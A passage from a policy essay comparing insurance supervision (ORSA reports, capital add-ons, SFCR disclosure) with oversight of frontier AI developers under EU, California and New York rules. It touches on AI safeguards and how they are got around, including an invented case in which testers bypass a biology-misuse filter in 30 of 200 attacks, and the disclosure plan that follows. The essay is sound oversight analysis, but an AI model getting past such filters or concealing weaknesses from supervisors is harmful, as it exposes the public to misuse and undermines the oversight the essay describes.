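and the add-on about €4 million. If the supervisor had good reason to expect the losses to arrive together, the add-on could be the full €30 million. The legal ratio would then fall from 160% to 123%. After the storm in the insurer's stress test, even with the new reinsurance, own funds of €132 million would fall short of a requirement of €135 million.

Second, the ORSA is part of the system of governance, so a very bad one can count as a governance failure even if nobody knows how much capital the insurer needs. One outdated scenario would not be enough. A supervisor would be more likely to find a failure if the insurer had submitted the same scenario for three years, ignored the supervisor's letters and could not say how many of its customers used the same software.

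#### How often supervisors use add-ons

Capital add-ons are rare. In 2019, nine national authorities had set them for 19 of 2,816 insurers, or about one in 150 (EIOPA, 2021). The number had barely changed since the end of 2016, when William Fry counted 20 insurers with add-ons, 15 of them in the UK. EIOPA's current statistics leave out the UK, so the number today may well be smaller.

Add-ons can be very large for the insurers that receive them. *EU supervisors set capital add-ons for 21 insurers in 2018*, a Risk.net article, found that the add-ons made up 32% of those insurers' combined SCR, raising the requirement about 47% above what it would otherwise have been. At one Norwegian insurer the share was 80%, so the add-on multiplied its requirement by five.

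The number is probably low partly because insurers usually fix problems before an add-on becomes necessary, and partly because supervisors are reluctant to impose one. In its report on 2017, EIOPA called the add-on a good measure when other measures were inadequate, but said that "various difficulties" seemed to have hampered its use.

### Reading many ORSAs together

A large insurance group may own companies in ten countries, each with its own supervisor. These supervisors meet in a "college", led by the supervisor of the whole group. XPRIMM's *EIOPA updates guidelines to facilitate information-sharing within supervisory colleges* reports that the guidelines now include provisions on sharing the group's ORSA. A supervisor who sees only the local company's report might read that the parent would send that company €50 million in a crisis. The group's ORSA could show that the parent had promised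 the same €50 million to three other subsidiaries.

Frontier developers also report to several authorities. A college of AI authorities could check whether a developer had described a model or incident the same way to each of them.

From 2027, supervisors will also pool ORSA results to look for risks to the whole financial system. Under the European Union's 2025 amendments, they must share the findings with the authority responsible for financial stability, if that authority is separate from the supervisor.

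Suppose ten insurers each plan to raise €200 million after a major storm by selling the same type of bond. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if buyers normally take only €500 million of these bonds in a month, selling €2 billion at once would drive down the price.

AI developers could easily make the same kind of mistake. Five of them might each plan to shut down a compromised model and move important customers, such as hospitals, to a competitor's. That would fail if one attack worked on all five models, or if the competitors had no spare computing power. A supervisor could find the problem by comparing the five plans, without knowing more about AI than the developers do.

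### What AI authorities can do in December 2026

| Authority | Information | Testing models | Orders to the developer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | It can demand documents and other information | It can test a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | It can require safeguards, or make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
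| California | It receives the reports required by SB 53 | No power under SB 53 | No power under SB 53 to stop a release | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | It will receive the reports required by the RAISE Act | No general power under the act | No power under the act to stop a release | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | None | None |

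The EU has by far the strongest powers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission can require a developer to meet its duty to assess systemic risk, and that power should be enough to make the developer redo a poor assessment. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

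California relies more on publicity and the courts. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. If a court counted each of OpenAI's 12 unpublished risk tiers as a separate violation, the fine could be at most $12 million. Ziosi treats SB 53 as a first step and thinks California will have to get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

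New York's law is similar. The UK government lacks statutory powers over AI developers, as the House of Commons business committee noted in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer lets it.

Insurance supervisors have intermediate powers that the American AI laws don't provide. Under SB 53, California can't order a developer to repeat its assessment, use a harsher scenario or postpone a release while staff look into a problem. It can sue, but a lawsuit is slow, and a prosecutor may hesitate to start one over a report that is merely weak.

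#### How many people would it take?

FMA's *Template C for the disclosure of quantitative aggregate statistical data* shows that Austria's insurance supervisor had the equivalent of 58 full-time staff at the end of 2023 and carried out 28 on-site inspections that year.

The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. The UK's institute has reported more than 100 technical staff. The institute may therefore be better equipped to challenge a developer's tests than authorities with the legal power to demand them.

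An AI authority would not need a large staff. If it had 58 people for five frontier developers, it could assign 11 or 12 to each, which is far more attention than most insurers get. Finding people with the right skills would be harder.

### Examiners inside the company

US bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. None of the AI laws in the table provides for this. The closest arrangement is METR's team at Anthropic, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order the company to do anything.

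The case for resident examiners is stronger in AI than in banking because a developer's risks change so quickly. An on-site examiner could learn the same day that staff had started using a new model to approve code. An authority that relied on quarterly summaries might find out three months later, when the next model could already be in training.

Examiners who work inside a company can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made by its London office, in what became known as the London Whale affair. Its main national supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank, but they did not follow up on routine reports that showed the trading portfolio exceeding its risk limits. Examiners who spend years in one company can also come to share its view of what is normal, or start to hope for a job there.

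An AI authority could begin by placing two or three examiners at each developer. They should have direct access to test results, incident logs and internal messages about releases, so that they don't depend on what managers choose to show them. Moving the examiners to another developer every two years would limit the risk of capture and let them compare companies. The authority should also assign someone at its own office to read what the examiners send back, since the London Whale losses grew while warnings in reports went unheeded.

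### Do AI supervisors know enough to challenge a report?

Developers pay far more than governments and employ many of the leading experts. An authority can both gain and lose experts, as happened with people who worked on Ziosi's report on California's law. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

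Insurance supervisors have had a milder form of the same problem. The IAIS recommends that they train their staff continuously and check the quality of reviews. The European Union's directive also lets supervisors require information from outside experts, such as auditors and actuaries.

Much of the review also takes less expertise than the objection implies. In the home insurer's case, the supervisor's staff found the outdated scenario by comparing two reports and asking for a list of software. An official with no training in machine learning could have asked why Anthropic counted a 49% chance and a 1% chance as the same answer in its February survey. It mostly takes patience to check whether a developer kept last year's promises or whether its forecasts came true.

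These methods will not catch a report that is consistent and complete but wrong. If a developer's testers failed to draw out a dangerous ability, its documents could all record that the model lacks it. Only someone able to run a better test would find the mistake, so an authority needs at least a small team that can do this or the power to bring one in. The Commission has that power. California and New York will have to rely on outsiders whom the developers admit voluntarily, or on the auditors that Illinois will require.

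### Will developers be honest with someone who can punish them?

Like an insurer writing an ORSA, a developer may fear that the supervisor will punish it for being frank. If the developer writes that its safeguards might fail, the supervisor could restrict its most profitable model.

Leniency alone would not solve this, because a company may also hide a problem to avoid the cost of fixing it. Suppose a developer discovers a weakness that would cost €20 million to repair. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that the authority will find out, order the repair and impose a fine, F, in millions of euros. Hiding the weakness costs less on average than reporting it if

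0.25 × (20 + F) < 20

which is true for any fine below €60 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is nowhere near that. The EU's maximum is well above it for a large company, since 3% of a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The calculation leaves out conscience, whistleblowers and bad publicity, all of which favour honesty, but it shows that an authority with very weak powers may not get candid reports either.

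The authority should therefore penalize concealment, and should usually respond to a weakness the developer reports itself by setting a deadline for fixing it. If the authority fined the developer €10 million for a weakness the developer had reported voluntarily, honesty would cost the developer €30 million, and the fine for concealment would have to exceed €100 million to outweigh that. Insurance supervisors already work roughly this way. The lower steps of the ladder are mostly requests for information and improvement, and capital add-ons are rare.

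An authority can't promise to be lenient about everything. If a developer reported that its newest model might help someone cause a pandemic, the authority would have to consider stopping the release, and the developer would know this before writing the report. Developers are therefore likely to be least candid about their most dangerous findings. For those, the authority should rely least on self-assessment and most on its own tests, resident examiners and staff willing to speak up.

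## What stays confidential and what is published

How frankly a company writes about its risks also depends on who else will read the report. EU insurers write some reports only for their supervisor and one for the public, so customers and competitors don't normally see an ORSA report. AI laws make a similar distinction, but a reader could also use an AI report to cause harm.

### Private reports and a public one

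| Report | Contents | Who reads it | How often, from 30 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA report | The company's own view of its risks and capital needs | Supervisor | Yearly, or every two years for small and non-complex insurers; also after a significant change |
| Regular supervisory report | Business, governance, risk profile, valuation and capital management | Supervisor | Every three years, or more often if the supervisor asks; up to five years for small and non-complex insurers |
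| Solvency and financial condition report (SFCR) | Similar subjects in less detail | Anyone | Yearly |

Outsourcing shows how the two general reports differ. The SFCR names the companies that do important work for the insurer and the countries they work in. Under the current rules, which EIOPA reproduces on its website, the regular supervisory report also includes the insurer's reasons for outsourcing the work and evidence that it oversees the provider properly.

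Article 64 of the EU's 2009 Solvency II directive binds the supervisor's current and former staff, and auditors and experts acting for it, to secrecy. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify any insurer. The main exceptions are criminal cases and, once an insurer is bankrupt or in compulsory winding-up, civil or commercial proceedings.

### What the SFCR contains

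The amended Article 51 divides the SFCR into two parts, which the insurer must publish together within 18 weeks of the end of its financial year. The European Union split the report because policyholders and professional analysts need different things from it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) limits the part for policyholders to five pages. That part covers the company's performance, own funds, capital requirements and material risks, and includes a standard paragraph explaining the requirements in plain terms.

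The part for professionals describes the system of governance, the valuation methods and the make-up of own funds. The insurer must also disclose any significant breach of its SCR during the year, even if it has since corrected it, and show any capital add-on separately with a short explanation. If the supervisor raised the home insurer's requirement from €100 million to €104 million because of its cyber policies, the increase would be public. An auditor must check the published balance sheet, except at small and non-complex insurers and captives (which insure only their own corporate group).

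Article 53 lets an insurer withhold information, with the supervisor's agreement, if publishing it would give competitors a significant undue advantage or if the insurer owes secrecy to its policyholders or business partners. The insurer must state in the SFCR that it has left something out and why. The 2009 text did not let insurers withhold information on capital management. The amended version also bars them from withholding information on their risk profile or on whether they have material exposure to climate change.

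Insurers sometimes have to publish information between annual reports. If an insurer significantly breaches its SCR and the supervisor does not obtain a realistic recovery plan within two months, the supervisor must make the insurer disclose the breach immediately. The insurer therefore has limited time to solve the problem in private.

### What the public learns about the ORSA

The SFCR has never had to include the ORSA's results. Under the older rules, set out in EIOPA's *System of governance*, the report must describe how the insurer carries out its ORSA, how often the board reviews and approves it, and how the insurer determined its own solvency needs. The revised rules keep only the last of these requirements. They also drop the requirement to describe the risk management system and the fit-and-proper policy.

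The European Commission made these cuts to reduce the burden on insurers. It published the final regulation on 18 February 2026, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). The public probably loses little, because an insurer could publish the same description of its process every year, regardless of what the process found.

The home insurer's SFCR would show own funds of €160 million, an SCR of €100 million and a ratio of 160%. The insurer would not have to reveal that a bad storm would reduce the ratio to 105% without new reinsurance. Only insurers that matter for financial stability must publish how sensitive their capital is to such events.

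### Stronger secrecy in the United States

The NAIC's model act gives ORSA reports more protection than EU law does. It treats them as confidential and as containing trade secrets, and exempts them from public-records laws and subpoenas. Nobody can use the regulator's copy as evidence in a private lawsuit, and the regulator's staff can't testify about it in one. The state's insurance commissioner can still use the report in official action against the insurer and share it with other regulators who agree in writing to keep it secret.

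Suppose an insurer writes in its ORSA that its claims department is so understaffed that it may be refusing valid claims. A customer who sues over a refused claim can't get that passage from the regulator. The customer could still ask the court for the company's ordinary staffing records, but would have to know to look for them.

Hausruckinger and Hanika find no direct American counterpart to the SFCR. Insurers' filings with the states are mostly numerical, with little or no room to discuss new risks. Publicly traded insurers publish a section on risk factors each year, and since 2023 a separate one on cybersecurity. Some states also require larger insurers to answer a survey on climate risk.

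### Should an ORSA be public?

The main argument for keeping the ORSA confidential is that it lets companies be more candid. A chief risk officer will more readily write that a reinsurer might fail if the reinsurer, the press and shareholders won't read it. This is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can't compare a confidential ORSA with the one the company would have written for publication.

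Publishing a report could also cause the failure it describes. If customers of a life insurer read that falling share prices could leave it short of capital, many might cash in their policies, forcing the insurer to sell investments quickly, perhaps at a loss. An ORSA also contains business plans that competitors would like to see. For example, they would like to know that the home insurer was considering doubling its cyber business, and at what point it would stop.

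Publication, on the other hand, lets outsiders find mistakes the supervisor missed, compare companies, and judge the supervisor. If an insurer warned of a danger in three private reports and the supervisor did nothing, nobody outside would know until the insurer failed, and perhaps not even then.

The amended Article 64 suggests a compromise by letting supervisors publish the results of stress tests that they or EIOPA organise, while each insurer's own tests stay private. Results from common tests are more useful to the public because every company faces the same event. Publishing them is also less likely to discourage candour, since the company didn't choose the scenario. An AI developer that calculated its risk twice, once with the regulator's inputs and once with its own, could publish the first result and send the second only to the regulator.

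### Do people read SFCRs, and do insurers respond?

Some investors seem to read SFCRs. Hausruckinger and Hanika cite a 2020 study by Gatzert and Heidinger, who found that share prices reacted when insurers published their first SFCRs, for the 2016 financial year. This finding covers only listed insurers, and a change in the share price doesn't show that managers then reduced any risk. The finding also doesn't show that households read the reports, and the five-page limit suggests that lawmakers thought the old format suited households badly.

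A 2026 study by Schwartze and Dobler found that insurers under more social or political pressure reported significantly more about their risks and risk management. This may mean that they examined their risks more carefully, or only that their communications staff wrote more.

The evidence that investors reward specific disclosures is somewhat better. Share prices tend to fall when companies reveal a cyber incident, but they fall less at companies that had already reported on how they govern their IT or prevent attacks. Even here, those companies may just have been better prepared.

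Hausruckinger and Hanika conclude that the effect of publication on emerging risks is unknown. The SFCR has had an open section for "other material risks", but nobody has established whether insurers use it for new dangers or concentrate on familiar ones such as market risk. They suggest that publication could still help by alerting insurers to risks their competitors have noticed. A frontier developer could similarly benefit from reading about a fault in another company's model.

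### Publication and secrecy in AI rules

Under the EU code of practice, a signatory sends its complete framework and model reports to the AI Office, and the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets in them. The signatory must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but the signatory can leave out anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

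That condition gives companies a lot of freedom, because the signatory is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. By contrast, Article 51 of Solvency II requires insurers to publish an SFCR whether or not they think it would be useful.

California's SB 53 requires publication by default but lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike insurers, they don't need a supervisor's permission to redact. SB 53 doesn't expressly let the state read the full version on request, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation.

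Other documents stay confidential. Under SB 53, the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or summaries of the risks from internal use of models. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised incident totals each year. Anonymised figures work well in insurance, where a single total can cover thousands of companies. With five frontier developers, readers could often guess which one had the incident, so the office may have to choose between publishing very little and identifying the company.

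The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may choose bad rules and those who wait may leave people unprotected. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, but evidence that only one state office can read will help much less, especially in other states and countries.

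New York and Illinois follow California's pattern of a public framework and private incident reports, so a developer can probably use much the same redacted framework in all three states. New York's new oversight office is also due to report on developers each year. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have distinguished more clearly between what the public and the state could see. Developers could have redacted the public copy, but the attorney general could have requested one with only the redactions that federal law required. An auditor in Illinois could similarly read the full framework and confirm that each redaction matches the reason given for it.

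### Anthropic's prospectus

Securities law produced one of the longest public accounts of a frontier developer's risks. A company must publish a prospectus that includes the main risks to investors before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section has 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's had (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

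Some of the content of Anthropic's SEC filing would belong in a catastrophic-risk self-assessment. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its safeguards as incomplete and acknowledged that people had already got around them. Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

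The length is partly a legal precaution. Investors who lose money can sue over a material risk that the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything and little reason to rank it. A reader learns that Anthropic's safeguards can fail, but not how often. The threat of lawsuits also protects investors more than California's AI law protects the public. That law limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, while investors who lost $5 billion because of a misleading prospectus could sue for billions.

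In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the prospectus as too reassuring, writing that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. One sentence quoted by ABC News does begin "Concerns have been raised", though it goes on to say that some of them came from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as revealing that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. An ORSA would have to connect a plan like that to its risks.

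In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers little of the risk to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the law than to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. A published self-assessment could serve as the second prospectus.

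Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. The SEC therefore had almost five months to ask questions before the public saw the filing. The SEC normally publishes its questions and the company's answers some weeks after it clears the sale. An AI authority could do the same, with any dangerous details removed, so that the public could see whether it had challenged the developer.

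### Why AI needs a different split

AI developers have a good reason for secrecy that insurers rarely have. If a developer published a method for getting past its safeguards, attackers could use it the same day, whereas publishing the home insurer's storm test would not make a storm more likely. Even attackers who learned only that a method exists would know that it is worth searching for.

The argument for publication is also stronger for AI developers than for insurers, because everyone is at risk, not only the developer's customers. A policyholder who distrusts an insurer can sometimes switch to another, but people who stop using a developer's AI would still be exposed to a pandemic it helped cause. Pressure on developers therefore has to come mainly from voters, journalists and researchers, who need more than a five-page summary.

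A company could use "public safety" as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. For each redaction, a regulator could ask whether the passage would help an attacker or only embarrass the company. A list of questions that a filter fails to block would help an attacker, while a statement that tests were three months late would only be embarrassing. The success rate of attacks falls in between, since a high rate might encourage attackers without showing them what to do.

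### Sorting one finding

The developer in the earlier invented report has models that would add 0.08 expected catastrophes a year without safeguards. Its board's limit is 0.01. In its last public report, the developer estimated that its safeguards removed 93% of the added risk, leaving 0.0056.

On 1 September a tester finds a new way around the filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. Staff use it in 200 test attacks, and 30 get through. If these tests are a fair sample, the safeguards now remove only 85% of the added risk, which leaves

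0.08 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.012

and puts the developer over its limit. The result is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that get through runs from about 11% to 21%, and the limit corresponds to 12.5%. The developer should report the estimate and the range now instead of waiting until it is sure. Staff repair the filter on 22 September.

| Part of the finding | Supervisor | Public |
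|---|---|---|
| The developer probably exceeded its limit, by how much and for how long | Within 7 days | After the repair, or within 30 days if that is sooner |
| Which safeguard failed, and the test results | Within 7 days | At the same time, in general terms |
| How other developers can check for the same fault | Within 7 days, so that it can warn them | No |
| Accounts that may have used the method | Yes | Only how many |
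| Release plans that the repair has delayed | Yes | No, because they are trade secrets |
| The exact wording of the attacks and the model's dangerous answers | No copy, but its specialists can read them at the developer's office | No |

The material in the last row goes into neither report because any copy could leak. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, 20 copies would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. The supervisor's specialists still need to see it, or they would have to take the developer's word for how serious it is.

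The three-week delay does the public little harm. Most people could not act on the news before the repair, while the supervisor can press the developer to switch off the affected feature. A longer delay is harder to defend because attackers may find the method themselves and the last public report still contains the figure of 93%. Without a deadline, the developer could also postpone the repair and the announcement. If it had no repair after 30 days, it should block the affected use of the model and then publish.

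Current law would not guarantee this result. In California, the finding would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive or escape its developer. A signatory of the EU code would have to tell the AI Office if the finding undermined its reasons for accepting the risk, but might decide that it didn't need to update the public summary.

The public notice could be short:

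> On 1 September we found a way around one of our safeguards against biological misuse. We estimate that our safeguards were removing about 85% of the added risk, not the 93% we last reported, so the remaining risk was above our board's limit. We informed our supervisor on 4 September and fixed the weakness on 22 September. New tests show that the safeguards now remove 94%. We do not know how long the weakness existed. We are withholding the method because it may work on other companies' models.
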